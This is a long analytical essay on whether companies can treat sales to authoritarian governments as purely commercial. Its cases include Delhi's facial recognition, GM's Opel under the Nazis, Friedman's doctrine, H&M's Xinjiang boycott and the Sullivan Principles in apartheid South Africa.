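# Doing business with authoritarian governments: whether commercial decisions can be kept apart from political ones

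## The question and the terms it needs

Business with authoritarian governments ranges from running a car factory in a one-party state to selling police software to an interior ministry. The argument over it is old. Athens imposed sanctions on Greek cities that traded with Sparta (Kriebitz, 2021, *Trading with the Enemy*, dissertation, Technical University of Munich), and during the Cold War Western governments ran a joint committee to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet Union. In both cases governments decided who could trade with whom. The question for a company is whether it can treat a sale to such a government as an ordinary commercial matter, or whether the sale is also a political act for which it must answer.

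Executives often reply with the separation claim, that a company's commercial decisions are not political and that nobody should judge or make them as if they were. There are three main competing positions. Engagement means staying in the country in the belief that the company's presence improves conditions there. The human-rights standard requires a company to find out what harm its business may involve and prevent it. Refusal means declining the sale, or leaving the market, on moral grounds.

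### Governments and products

An authoritarian government is one that voters cannot remove in free elections and that independent courts do not effectively bind. This matters to a supplier because a government that cannot lose an election faces few consequences for misusing what it buys. Where courts do not bind the state, a company has nowhere to appeal an abusive order, and a ministry can break its written promise about how it will use a product.

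Countries with such governments make up a large part of the world market. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The autocracies held 74% of the world's people. The survey sorts them into two types. Closed autocracies, such as China, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, hold no multiparty elections for the executive. Electoral autocracies, such as Russia and Türkiye, hold these elections, but freedom of expression and association, or the fairness of the vote, falls short of democratic standards.

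Authoritarian rule is a matter of degree, and the line between democracies and autocracies is blurred. Nord and colleagues put the number of autocracies between 84 and 105, allowing for measurement error. A company with a rule against selling to dictatorships would have to decide whether to sell to Mexico and Indonesia, which fall just on the autocratic side of the line, and to India, which the survey lists as an electoral autocracy although its courts do give orders to the police.

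A company that works abroad deals with a host government, in the country where it sells or operates, and a home government, in the country where it has its headquarters. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) use "host" and "home" in much the same way. They also note that international human rights law generally neither requires home states to regulate what their companies do abroad nor forbids them to. A sale may therefore be legal in both countries simply because neither has legislated on it.

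A dual-use product, such as a chip, a database or a camera network, has both harmless and harmful uses. Lawyers often use the term more narrowly. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, a summary on the European Union's legal website, defines dual-use items as those that can serve both civil and military purposes. Police equipment fits that definition badly, since a police force is a civilian body and can use the same camera to look for a lost child or a dissident. The EU's dual-use regulation has moved some way towards the wider sense by also controlling surveillance technology that governments may use to repress their own people. Kriebitz also uses the wider sense, classing artificial intelligence as dual-use because it can advance or damage human rights.

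### Operating, obeying and supplying

People who argue about doing business with authoritarian governments often have different activities in mind. A company may simply operate in the country, hiring staff, paying taxes and selling products such as shampoo. It may obey the government's orders, for example by censoring posts or handing over a user's messages. It may also supply the state itself with police software, cameras or AI.

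The company's connection to the harm differs in each case. A company that only operates in a country helps the regime diffusely, through tax revenue and perhaps through the contentment that jobs bring. Measuring that help requires studying whole economies over many years. Obeying an order has a much more direct effect. An employee deletes a post or looks up an account, and the police may then arrest one identifiable person. When a company supplies the state, officials do the harm, but with a tool the company made for them and may still be maintaining. The UN principles reflect some of these differences. They separate harm that a company causes or contributes to from harm linked to its products only through a business relationship, and they count relationships with state bodies as business relationships.

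One company can easily do all three. A cloud provider that opens a data centre employs local engineers, receives demands for customers' data and may rent computing power to the security services. A defence of one kind of dealing therefore does not carry over to the others. Evidence that foreign factories raise wages, for example, has no bearing on whether it is acceptable to sell wiretaps. The boundaries also depend on how much of the economy the state owns. Where it owns the banks and the telephone network, selling them office software means selling to the state.

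### Any government, or one's own

"Leave politics to the politicians" can mean that a company should cooperate with any government, treating them all as customers or lawful authorities without judging them. It can also mean that a company should defer to its own government, because foreign policy is that government's job.

As long as the home government permits a sale, the two theses lead to the same decision, and a speaker can switch between them without noticing. They differ when governments disagree. Suppose a host government orders a company to deliver and the home government tells it to stop. Cooperation with any government doesn't settle what the company should do, since both are governments. Under deference, the company stops, but it is no longer neutral, because it now sells to its government's friends and not to its government's rivals.

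Deferring to its home government doesn't keep a company away from dictators either. Kriebitz describes a realist school which holds that states should expand or cut trade according to national interest, and that the partner's form of government is secondary. He notes that many realists might prefer an allied dictatorship to a competing democracy. A company that defers to a realist home government will end up with the same preferences. A company from an authoritarian country, such as a Chinese camera maker, will be deferring to an authoritarian government. And if the home government has no policy on a sale, which is quite likely given the gap in international law, the company has nothing to defer to.

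### The interior ministry's request

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the positions. The interior ministry of a country that jails protesters asks a foreign company for software that matches faces across a city's cameras. The ministry says it wants to find missing children. The company would be supplying a dual-use product to a state with a bad record, for a stated purpose that nobody objects to.

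Under the separation claim, the company may sell if the sale is lawful, and how the ministry then uses the software is the ministry's responsibility. An advocate of engagement would also lean towards selling, but because a supplier can press for limits on how the police use the software, and because contact with foreign firms may soften the regime over time. Under the human-rights standard, the company should investigate first, sell only if it can prevent or reduce the harm it foresees, and consider walking away if it cannot influence the ministry. A defender of refusal would turn the ministry down, because software that can identify a child in a crowd can also identify a protester.

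Most of the elements of this case have occurred in Delhi. In January 2018 the city's high court directed the police to use facial recognition to find missing children (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). The purpose was genuine, and in a trial on around 45,000 children the police recognised 2,930 as missing within four days, according to Identity Week's *Delhi police used facial recognition to track down 3000 missing children*. These figures come from a government affidavit and count matches; a match does not mean that a child was reunited with their family. In December 2019 the police used the same software on the crowd at a rally of the prime minister, Narendra Modi. A police spokesman confirmed this to the press without giving details, The Independent reported. The Carnegie Endowment found that by the following month the police were also using facial recognition to monitor peaceful protests, without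 any legal oversight.

The practice has since grown. Deccan Chronicle's *Facial Tech At Protest Sparks Privacy Row* describes a later demonstration at which police said the technology had helped them identify more than 2,500 people with criminal backgrounds and keep troublemakers out. Student and digital-rights groups replied that scanning everyone could frighten people away from lawful assembly. Tarun Wig, co-founder of the supplier Innefu, told The Hindu that the police had bought the software to find missing children.

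Delhi is a milder case than the invented one, because a court started the programme and no foreign company had to decide whether to trust a distant ministry's assurances. One city is also little evidence of how often this happens. But the episode shows that an official purpose can be sincere, and can even be achieved, without limiting what the police do with the system a year or two later.

Microsoft has faced a request almost identical to the invented one. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Stanford conference in April 2019 that the company had declined to put facial recognition on cameras throughout the capital of a country that Freedom House, an American group that rates political liberty, considers "not free". Voice of America reported that he cited the effect on freedom of assembly and did not name the country. Microsoft had also turned down a law-enforcement agency that wanted to scan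 the face of everyone its officers pulled over, because software trained mostly on pictures of white men would have led police to hold innocent women and minorities more often. But it accepted a contract for a prison. The company was therefore choosing among buyers and uses, and had no general objection to selling facial recognition to public authorities.

A company that wants to leave the decision to the law may find that the law does not settle it. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) cover situations close to the invented case but leave it open. Cameras that film people in public places are not cyber-surveillance items under the guidelines, though a whole system that combines cameras with AI might be. Face-matching software that analyses stored video may also fall under the rules, but only if it was designed mainly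 for covert surveillance. Surveillance in a public square can count as covert if the authorities use the data for purposes they have not told people about, which fits fairly well a system announced as a way to find lost children and then used on marchers.

The exporter itself must notify its national authority if it is aware that the buyer intends to use such an item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Being aware means having positive knowledge of the intended misuse, not just knowing that it is possible, although the exporter must have taken steps to find out. The ministry's record would be a red flag under the guidelines. But the company has no document that mentions protesters, and a careful exporter could do its checks and honestly conclude that it has nothing to notify. A company's assurance that it makes only lawful sales therefore does not rule out sales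 to buyers who will use the items for repression.

### What companies owe and what trade does

Disputes about such a sale tend to repeat themselves because they mix two kinds of disagreement, which Kriebitz's dissertation separates. He argues that every moral judgment about trade with non-democracies draws on a normative premise about which goals or principles should govern trade, and that most also need a causal premise about how trade or its absence affects those goals. Research can confirm or refute the causal premise but not the normative one.

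His illustration is the old European ban on charging interest. The normative premise was that rulers should above all safeguard political stability. The causal premise was that lending at interest undermines stability because the lender gains at other people's expense. A critic could reject the ban on either of two independent grounds: by denying that stability is the highest aim, or by accepting that aim and showing that moneylending does not threaten it.

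Applied to trade, the method shows that some fierce opponents share the goal of democratization but disagree about how to achieve it. Supporters of what Kriebitz calls "change through trade" believe that commerce spreads wealth and contacts that push a regime towards democracy. Supporters of "change through confrontation" believe that commerce enriches the regime and that cutting off trade can force reform. Because this is a disagreement about cause and effect, evidence should be able to change their minds, though perhaps slowly, since one side often has decades in mind and the other a few years.

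Such evidence cannot settle other disagreements. Kriebitz observes that someone who would restrict trade to punish a government for its crimes needs no causal premise. That person will not change position on learning that the restriction reformed nobody. People also rank goals differently. If the most important goal is to lift the population out of poverty, trade that leaves the secret police unchanged may still be good.

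In the interior ministry's case, the normative premise might be that a company should not help police to jail peaceful protesters. The causal premise would be that this software, in this ministry's hands, would do so. The record in Delhi bears only on the causal premise. An advocate of engagement can accept the normative premise and still favour the sale, trusting the contract to keep the software away from protests. A defender of the separation claim rejects the normative premise, or at least denies that a company should be the one to apply it. Some speakers change premises midway, as when an executive first says that the company's presence will open the country up and then, when it does not, that the country's politics were never the company's business. These are different arguments, and the failure of the first does not strengthen the second.

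Kriebitz ends by calling for caution and proportionality, on the grounds that the definitions are vague, the causal links uncertain and the norms in conflict. That is reasonable advice for scholars and legislators, but it is of little help to a company with a tender deadline. His dissertation deals mostly with trade between countries, where the causal question is how more or less commerce affects a regime. A single company must also ask whether its own sale changes anything if a competitor is ready to make it instead.

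## The claim that business should stay out of politics

In April 1939, a few weeks after German troops marched into Prague, a General Motors shareholder objected to the company's business in Nazi Germany. The reply from Alfred Sloan, the chairman, is one of the clearest statements on record of the claim that business should stay out of politics. He argued that an international business should operate "without regard to the political beliefs of its management" or those of the countries where it works. The philosopher Daniel Little's *Multinational corporate accountability and control during the Nazi period* (2021) quotes the passage from Henry Ashby Turner's *General Motors and the Nazis*, a history based on the company's internal records. *Hitler's Carmaker*, a popular series by the journalist Edwin Black for History News Network, gives the date and also quotes Sloan as saying that such matters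 "should not be considered the business of the management".

Sloan's reasons were partly financial. According to Black, Sloan thought that interfering in Nazi affairs would alienate GM's hosts and endanger its profits. *Profits über Alles!* (Pauwels 2003), a polemical essay on American companies and Hitler, reports that Sloan defended the German business as highly profitable. But in the letter Sloan also stated a principle that would apply even if the business had been losing money.

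### What Opel was making

GM's German business was Adam Opel, the country's largest carmaker. GM bought 80% of it in March 1929 and owned all of it two years later, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources. That October Sloan promised Opel's dealers that the firm would remain "a thoroughly German institution". In the same speech he suggested that a lower car tax might bring the German treasury just as much revenue, because people would buy more cars. GM evidently took an interest in German policy where it affected sales.

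After 1933, Hitler's currency rules made it almost impossible to take profits out of Germany. GM reinvested its profits there and more than doubled the value of its original investment, according to Burleigh's (2006) *Review of Henry Ashby Turner Jr.'s General Motors and the Nazis*. Pauwels puts the 1938 earnings of Opel, GM's German subsidiary, at 35 million Reichsmarks, or almost $14 million.

When Sloan wrote his letter, Opel was still selling cars to civilians, but the army had become an important customer. According to Black's series for History News Network, the military bought almost 17% of the three-ton Blitz trucks Opel sold in 1937 and 29%, or about 6,000 trucks, in 1938. The rest went to other buyers, some of them industries tied to rearmament. Burleigh writes that Opel also cultivated the army and the air force and began making gears and parts for the Junkers 88 bomber. Once the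 war began, military orders displaced nearly all the civilian ones. Opel also came to rely on forced labour. Little's *Forced labor and multinational corporations* (2021) describes a prison camp built in July 1940 at Opel's main plant in Rüsselsheim, which soon held 600 French and Belgian prisoners of war.

Historians agree that Opel helped to arm Germany, but disagree about how willingly GM, its American owner, went along and how much it could have prevented. Bradford Snell, a congressional staff member, told Congress in 1974 that GM kept complete control of its German warplane factory for nearly a year after Germany declared war on the United States. *Working for the Enemy* (2000), by four historians, rejects that claim, as Little notes, but finds that GM collaborated willingly in the conversion to arms production. Turner concluded that GM had only weak control over Opel even before the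 war and almost none after 1941.

In a published reply to Black, General Motors cites Turner's finding that its executives tried to evade Nazi demands to convert the main factory. However, the Seattle Times' *U.S. Dealings With Nazi Germany* (1998) reports typewritten notes by James Mooney, GM's head of overseas operations, showing that he took part in partially converting the same factory to make bomber engines and parts. Turner's position also calls for caution because GM commissioned the archive work behind his book while former forced labourers were suing the company. Burleigh, who admires the book, considers it independent of the lawsuits, but writes that American executives knew perfectly well what Opel was producing and used euphemisms such as "special products".

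Black's series needs checking too. He calls war the "intended purpose" of the factories GM built in the 1930s, which is an overstatement because the company was selling cars to the public until the summer of 1939. He also converts a tax saving of $22.7 million into $285 billion of modern money, which is a thousand times too high. A remark that people often attribute to Sloan, that GM was "too big" for "petty international squabbles", is weakly sourced, and Black writes only that Sloan "reportedly" made it. The letter is better sourced because Turner also quotes it.

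The dispute about who controlled Opel after 1941 has little bearing on the letter. In April 1939, when Sloan wrote it, GM owned every share in Opel and had the legal power to remove its directors. Sloan told the shareholder that GM ought not to concern itself with German politics. He did not argue that GM was unable to act, although distance, language and a ruthless regime made its power hard to use.

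### The argument in full

Sloan asserted his principle more than he argued for it. Later writers and executives have supplied the reasons, and the fullest version of the argument has four premises:

1. Managers work for the owners, and owe them as much profit as they can make within the law.
2. Judging governments is a political task, which belongs to voters and the people they elect.
3. A seller does not endorse its customers, any more than an electricity company or a defence lawyer does.
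4. The law of the host country binds everyone who operates there.

The conclusion is that a company may serve any lawful customer, including any government.

Critics of this argument tend to overlook its appeal. A large company that chooses its customers by their politics has a great deal of power over other people. A bank could close the accounts of a party it disliked, and a few software firms could stop hospitals from working in countries they refused to serve. People who distrust corporate power have good reason to want companies to serve everyone and keep their opinions to themselves.

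### What managers owe the owners

The economist Theodore Levitt expressed this distrust of corporate power in an early defence of profit-seeking, "The Dangers of Social Responsibility", which the *Harvard Business Review* published in 1958. He feared that companies that took responsibility for society's welfare would end up running society, much as the Church had in the Middle Ages. He wanted them to pursue profit, observe ordinary honesty and leave the rest to government.

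The Chicago economist Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). He wrote that an executive is an employee of the owners and must run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible. An executive who gives up profit for a social cause is therefore spending the money of stockholders, customers or employees. Friedman compared this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, and he thought those jobs belonged to a government with elections, courts and a separation of powers. He added that activists who turn to companies have usually failed to persuade their fellow citizens and are trying to get what they want by undemocratic means.

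Friedman does not discuss doing business with dictatorships, but his reasoning extends to it easily. If Sloan had given up the army's truck orders out of dislike for Hitler, GM's stockholders would have paid for a foreign policy that Congress had not adopted. The complaint from one stockholder would not have changed that. Friedman objects that stockholders who press a company to act responsibly, as in a campaign at GM that he cites, are trying to make the other owners contribute against their will.

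Friedman's doctrine leaves more room for refusing business than its reputation suggests. If the owners want something other than profit, the manager should pursue that. Friedman doesn't object to a sole proprietor turning away a customer on moral grounds, because the proprietor is spending his own money. An executive may also refuse, as a private person, to work for a particular corporation. The tax argument therefore applies mainly to hired managers in companies with many shareholders.

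Friedman's argument also has a limit that people often leave out when they quote him. Managers have to keep within society's ground rules, which for Friedman include "ethical custom" as well as the law. Boise State University's *Duties and Stakeholder Theory*, a textbook chapter, observes that once companies have to behave ethically, much of the disagreement between Friedman and his critics is about what ethics requires. The limit is harder to apply to a company operating abroad, because Friedman had a single society in mind. In 1939, German law required things that an American stockholder could find abhorrent, and much of German official custom approved of them. The essay doesn't establish which country's rules should govern an American-owned subsidiary in Rüsselsheim.

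A defender could read "ethical custom" narrowly, as Levitt might have, to mean honesty and keeping promises. Those rules are much the same everywhere, so it would mostly not matter whose custom applies. But the doctrine would then permit any legal and honest sale, however cruel its purpose. A broader reading would rule out some of those sales, but the manager would then have to make the moral judgment that keeping business out of politics was supposed to make unnecessary.

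Friedman's case for markets also depends on consent. In his ideal market, nobody can coerce anybody else, and every party to a deal benefits or stays out of it. That describes a truck maker's sale to an army well enough, but the people the army invades are not parties to the deal and cannot stay out of it. The democratic part of his argument has a similar gap. His charge that activists are evading the ballot box has some merit in the company's home country, where voters could ask for an embargo, but it doesn't apply to the subjects of a dictatorship, because they have no free elections.

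Treating every refusal as a tax is also a problem, because hired managers have only the authority that owners can give them. If it would be wrong for the owners to help the police imprison peaceful protesters, hiring someone to do it for them does not make it right, and a manager who declines takes nothing the owners were entitled to. Whether a given sale is wrong in that way remains open, but the duty to the owners cannot settle it, because that duty covers only what the owners may rightly do.

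### Passing judgment on governments

Two main arguments support the idea that executives should not judge governments. The first is that unelected executives have no mandate to make foreign policy. The second is that they lack the competence. Friedman points out that nothing in the way a company picks its executives makes them experts on inflation, and the same goes for diplomacy. GM's own history supports his point. Mooney, a GM executive, tried to make peace between Germany and the Allies, travelling between Hitler, Roosevelt and the British Foreign Office. Burleigh portrays him as self-important, with a simplistic view of the world.

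The usual reply is that a company cannot stay out of politics, because selling and refusing to sell both have political effects. Opel's trucks carried German soldiers into Poland. If GM had stopped making them a year earlier, the army would have had fewer trucks or needed another supplier, and some workers would have lost their jobs. On this view, Sloan was taking part in politics even if he did not want to.

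The reply is correct about effects, but if every decision with political effects is political, then so is opening a bakery near a barracks, and the word no longer distinguishes some decisions from others. Sloan could have granted that the trucks had political consequences and still maintained that GM sold them for commercial reasons, without wishing to help or hinder anyone's politics. The separation claim is more plausible as a claim about a company's motives than about the effects of its decisions.

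Good or neutral motives do not remove responsibility, though, because people answer for harm they foresee as well as harm they intend. A chemical firm that empties its tanks into a river does not want to poison the village downstream, but nobody accepts that as an excuse. If GM's executives knew what their "special products" were for, their lack of a political motive is a weak defence.

Executives' lack of political expertise also matters less here than in Friedman's example. Predicting whether an embargo will bring down a dictator takes expertise, and executives are probably bad at it. But they can find out that an order comes from the army, or that a part fits a bomber, from the order book and the drawings alone.

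### The electricity company and the defence lawyer

Those who think business should stay out of politics compare a company that sells to a government to an electricity company that supplies a murderer's house, or a lawyer who defends him, neither of whom most people would blame. They argue that the company is likewise providing a service, and that the government is responsible for how it uses that service.

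The comparison works well for ordinary goods. An electricity company usually has to connect everyone in its area on the same terms, and most people would be alarmed if it began asking about their opinions. Its neutrality protects dissidents most of all, since they would be the first to lose their supply. The same is largely true of shampoo, bus tickets and telephone lines. Even in a dictatorship, it is worth defending the neutrality of a telephone company that connects both the government's supporters and its opponents.

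A phone company that connects a government's supporters and opponents on equal terms is neutral between citizens. If it agrees to tap the opponents' lines for the secret police, it is no longer neutral, even if it says that it is still serving all its customers, including the police, without judging any of them. Wiretapping serves the police by harming other customers, so the company cannot provide it on equal terms to the state and the people the state persecutes.

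The lawyer is a weaker model still. Society tolerates one-sided advocacy because the client faces a prosecutor, and a judge hears both. The defendant is also usually weaker than the state. A company that supplies an authoritarian government is helping the stronger party, with no opposing counsel and no independent judge. People who use the analogy also tend to omit that lawyers may defend a client for a past crime but may not knowingly help the client commit another.

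Opel shows how neutrality towards a government can turn into taking its side. Burleigh writes that the firm moved one or two Jewish managers elsewhere and sent a Jewish metallurgist to GM's British subsidiary. In Black's harsher account for History News Network, Opel dismissed long-serving executives and dealers of Jewish descent, lent vehicles free to the local storm troopers, and gave 75,000 Reichsmarks towards a Nazi regional leader's headquarters. Even in Burleigh's account, a company that claimed to have no politics was sorting its staff by the regime's racial categories.

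### Obeying the law of the host country

A foreign company has no right to choose which local laws to obey. Countries expect foreign firms on their soil to obey their laws, and would resent a Chinese or Saudi company that ignored them on grounds of conscience. Companies that put themselves above local authorities have an ugly history, including the colonial trading companies with their private armies. When a company disobeys, the people imprisoned are often local staff, while the executives who made the decision are safe at headquarters.

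These are good reasons for a company to obey the law where it can, but they do not show that it may serve any lawful customer. A company that operates in a country is bound by its laws, but those laws rarely require a company to enter the country, let alone to sell police software to its interior ministry from abroad. A company that could have declined such a contract therefore cannot justify signing it as a legal obligation.

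A rule of selling only to lawful customers does little when the customer makes the law. In a country with independent courts, a judge may rule that the police have no power to buy or use a certain system. An authoritarian government can grant itself that power, even just before the purchase. Everything it buys is then lawful, so the rule excludes no one except perhaps the government's opponents.

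Legal compulsion is rarely complete. Snell argued that refusing to help with war preparations would have led to confiscation, and he may have been right about Opel as a whole. But Little points out that Opel largely avoided using concentration-camp prisoners while Daimler-Benz was very willing to use them, so a company under the same regime could at least decline to use prisoners. Ford's plant in Cologne took about 50 men from Buchenwald in August 1944. After the war, American military courts tried executives of IG Farben, Krupp and Flick, partly over slave labour, although the German state had authorised it. Under the UN's current standard, companies facing a conflict between local law and human rights should honour the principles of human rights as far as they can.

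### Governments that reject the separation

Business can stay out of politics only if the host government also accepts the separation, and Nazi Germany did not. When 260 workers at Rüsselsheim briefly stopped work, the Gestapo came to arrest the ringleaders. Turner concluded that by 1936 the Americans had acquiesced in the politicization of factory life and had retreated into the background to conceal the firm's foreign ownership. Three years later, Sloan wrote that GM should ignore German politics.

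More recent examples come from China. In 2020 the Swedish clothing retailer H&M said it was concerned about reports of forced labour in Xinjiang, the western region where the authorities had detained large numbers of Uyghurs, and would stop using cotton from there. The statement attracted little notice in China until March 2021, when the European Union, Britain, the United States and Canada imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang. Two days later the Communist Youth League denounced H&M on social media. Chinese shopping platforms removed its goods, map apps stopped showing its shops, and some landlords closed their H&M branches. More than a year passed before H&M returned to Tmall, one of the country's largest online marketplaces.

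During the boycott, Xu Guixiang, a spokesman for the Xinjiang government, told companies not to politicise their economic behaviour. His words match Sloan's principle, but he used them to condemn a retailer's choice of cotton, which is a basic commercial decision for a clothing company.

By January 2021 the United States had blocked imports of Xinjiang cotton, so a retailer selling in both the United States and China could not treat the cotton as an ordinary input, even if it said nothing in public. A defender of the separation claim might argue that H&M brought the boycott on itself by speaking publicly and should have changed suppliers quietly. This argument has some force, since the boycott began with H&M's statement.

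HSBC also came under political pressure after staying silent. In 2020 the London-based bank, which makes most of its profit in Asia, took no public position on the national security law Beijing was preparing for Hong Kong. Leung Chun-ying, a former chief executive of the territory, criticised the bank for failing to support the law. Within days its head of Asian business had signed a petition supporting the law, and British and American politicians were attacking HSBC for that. In 2018 China's aviation regulator had told foreign airlines to stop listing Taiwan as a separate country on their websites, and most complied at least in part.

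These cases show that a company cannot guarantee its own neutrality. It can stay out of politics only as long as both governments allow it to, and a company with factories and shops in the country has a lot to lose if either government stops. Because the cases are a selection of conspicuous failures, they do not show that neutrality is impossible everywhere. Many companies have sold shampoo in China for decades without being asked for their political views.

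### Separating business from ethics

The separation claim is easy to confuse with what scholars of business ethics call the "separation thesis", the idea that business and ethics are distinct subjects, so that a business decision has no moral content and a moral decision has no business content. R. Edward Freeman, an American philosopher best known for arguing that managers should weigh the interests of everyone a company affects, introduced the term in the 1990s to attack the idea. *The Impossibility of the Separation Thesis* (Harris and Freeman, 2008) argues that nobody can separate the two, and that trying to do so harms both research and practice. For example, Opel's decision about how many trucks to build for the army was a question of margins and capacity, but it also helped determine how far the army could drive.

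Most of Freeman's colleagues agreed that the separation thesis was wrong, but Joakim Sandberg, a Swedish philosopher, then pointed out that they did not agree on what it was. Some versions concern the meaning of words, such as whether "profitable" can be free of moral content. Others describe how businesspeople think, or propose how they should think. Still others are moral claims, for instance that the ordinary rules of right and wrong do not apply in business. Wempe (2008), in *Understanding the Separation Thesis*, counts nine versions in Sandberg's paper and doubts that so much precision is useful.

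An executive who says "this is purely a business decision" may mean only that nobody at the meeting mentioned ethics, which could well be true but would not justify the decision. Or he may mean that ethics has no place in such a meeting, and that claim needs an argument. Harris and Freeman's objection that facts and values are mixed together counts against anyone who tries to separate business decisions from ethical ones, but it does not by itself establish what a company owes to the people its customers may harm.

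The claim that business should stay out of politics is more defensible than the claim that it can be kept apart from ethics. Ethics applies to everything a person does, including their work, but politics is a narrower activity, and people often have good moral reasons to keep it out of their jobs. A judge should not favour her party, a civil servant should serve ministers of either side, and a surgeon should operate on patients regardless of their politics. A company can similarly argue that private firms are too powerful to be allowed political preferences, and that it respects the public by staying out of politics. This is close to Levitt's worry, which remains a serious one.

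But a person who defends the claim in this way is making an ethical argument, and has to weigh it against other ethical considerations. A surgeon who treats all patients alike still may not help the police interrogate one of them, and saying that she keeps out of politics would not excuse her. Little rejects Sloan's language for a related reason, holding that a multinational must be vigilant about the political and military choices of its host governments. That standard may require more foresight than companies have, but a less demanding one is enough to answer Sloan. He could decline to say what he thought of National Socialism, and leave the US government to decide whether Americans should trade with Germany at all. But whether GM should build trucks for the German army was a question about GM's own conduct, and the shareholder was entitled to an answer.

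## The case for staying and engaging

Supporters of engagement believe that a foreign company can be a good influence on the country where it does business. Sloan did not argue this about Germany when he answered General Motors' shareholder in 1939, but many executives have since said something like it about other countries.

The argument for staying is incompatible with the claim that commercial decisions can be kept apart from political ones. A company that defends its presence on the grounds that it will make a country freer has accepted that others may judge its business by its political effects.

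### From gentle manners to gas pipelines

The idea that trade improves people is much older than the modern company. Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that commerce softens manners and inclines nations to peace because they come to need each other. Richard Cobden, the English manufacturer and politician who negotiated a trade treaty with France in 1860, expected free trade to reduce war and poverty. Kriebitz traces Cobden's efforts to a wish to end pauperism. Neither man argued mainly that trade would turn a foreign autocracy into a democracy.

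German politicians came closer to that claim. In 1963 Egon Bahr, an adviser to the mayor of West Berlin, proposed "change through rapprochement" with the communist East. The phrase later became "change through trade", which German leaders used to justify buying Russian gas and investing in China. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 discredited the Russian half of the policy, and Germany suspended a new gas pipeline two days before it began. A defender could still point to the peaceful end of communist rule in Eastern Europe. But the invasion and the end of communist rule both had many causes besides trade, so statistical studies of many countries are a better test than either.

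### How a company might do good

The most familiar argument from supporters of engagement is that foreign firms create jobs, jobs create a middle class, and the middle class eventually demands a say in government. Michael Santoro, an American business ethicist, made another argument in *Profits and Principles* (2000). He wrote that foreign companies in China could have a human rights "spin-off", because employees who win promotion on merit and learn to speak up in meetings may come to expect the same outside work. He expected this from firms that trained skilled staff to build a Chinese market, and much less from firms that came for cheap labour.

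Companies may also spread information through the products they sell, set an example by refusing to pay bribes, or use their access to ministers to argue for restraint. In *The Role of Business in Fostering Peaceful Societies* (2004), the American business law scholars Timothy Fort and Cindy Schipani connected several of these mechanisms to the prevention of violence. Their book helped establish a field known as "business for peace".

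Ó Laoghaire (2023), in *Let Slip the Dogs of Commerce*, gives an example of private diplomacy that seems to have worked. During a military stand-off between India and Pakistan in 2002, American technology companies told Indian officials that a war would make them look for other places to do business. Indian rhetoric softened, and the warning appears to have contributed. The companies had influence because India's development plans depended on them and they could credibly threaten to leave. India was also a democracy, whose government had to worry about voters' jobs.

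Researchers in the field have become more cautious, according to Ó Laoghaire. Most now think that no single approach works everywhere, and that a company's jobs and money can upset a fragile community and set off new conflict. Much of their work concerns civil wars, where a firm can bring both sides together by hiring from each. There is no obvious equivalent in a stable police state.

Ó Laoghaire adds a humanitarian reason for staying. If people depend on a company for something basic, such as medicine or a living wage, its departure would harm them, whatever the effect on the regime. This argument can hold even if the company's presence changes nothing politically.

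### The Sullivan Principles in South Africa

One of the best-documented attempts at engagement also began at General Motors. In 1971 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister and civil rights leader from Philadelphia, joined its board. Möckel's *Die Sullivan Principles (1977)*, a German history of the code named after him, recounts that Sullivan was the only director to support a shareholder resolution calling on American firms to leave South Africa. The country was then under apartheid, a system of racial segregation and white rule that denied the Black majority the vote.

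After a visit in 1975 Sullivan tried a different approach. On 1 March 1977 he launched a voluntary code for American companies in South Africa, and twelve signed it, among them GM, Ford, IBM and Mobil. Webb (2023), in *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible*, lists their six promises:

1. No racial segregation in canteens, toilets and workplaces.
2. Fair employment practices for everyone.
3. Equal pay for equal or comparable work.
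4. Training to prepare substantial numbers of Black and other non-white workers for better jobs.
5. More of them in management and supervision.
6. Better housing, transport, schooling, recreation and health care for employees.

Möckel writes that the companies had insisted the code require nothing contrary to South African law, and the text mentions neither apartheid nor human rights. Some executives still found it too political. Two weeks before the launch, Mobil's president warned Sullivan that interfering in a sovereign country would invite "government-to-government confrontation".

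The consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded the signatories using questionnaires the companies filled in themselves. The top grade meant "making good progress" and the lowest meant a company needed to become more active. A company with a bad grade faced embarrassment but no penalty. Signatories paid an annual fee of $1,200 to $8,400 towards the programme, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* (1986).

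Signatories made the fastest progress in desegregating canteens and changing rooms. In 1981, 95% of the signatories that responded said they had desegregated all their facilities. That figure comes from the auditor's fifth report, which Schmidt uses to argue against the code in *One Step--in the Wrong Direction* (1982). Pay for Black workers was also rising by a larger percentage than pay for whites. But 97% of managers were white, and only 34 of 39,183 African employees were training for management. Black and white employees rarely did the same job, so equal pay for equal work changed little, and a changing room open to everyone in a work area might still serve only one race. The signatories also employed just 0.7% of the country's Black, mixed-race and Asian workers.

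Colgate-Palmolive had the highest rating even while it refused to meet the union that was organising its Black workers. Sullivan had extended the code in 1979 to support their right to unionise, and the union's organiser, Chris Bonner, used this to press the company and wrote to Sullivan for help. Colgate gave way in 1981, after sixteen months, by which time the union had called a national boycott of the company's soap and toothpaste and voted to strike. Webb concludes that workers made a weak code useful by turning it against their employers. That counts as a benefit of the American presence, though Colgate did not intend it.

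It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the code. In 1979 a South African government commission recommended legalising Black unions and ending the reservation of skilled jobs for whites. Sullivan's evaluators claimed that the code had prompted these recommendations, but manufacturers were short of skilled workers and so had their own reasons to train Black staff. Pat Horn, a union activist, told Webb that workers at American firms generally fared better than those at South African ones, but Emma Mashinini, a union leader, saw little difference and called the code "just good cosmetics for the outside world". Most of the studies that Möckel reviews find modest effects.

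Desmond Tutu, then general secretary of the South African Council of Churches, objected to the aim itself. "We do not want apartheid to be made more comfortable," he told Schmidt. He also disputed that economic growth would help Black people, pointing out that South Africa had been through many booms without the benefits reaching them.

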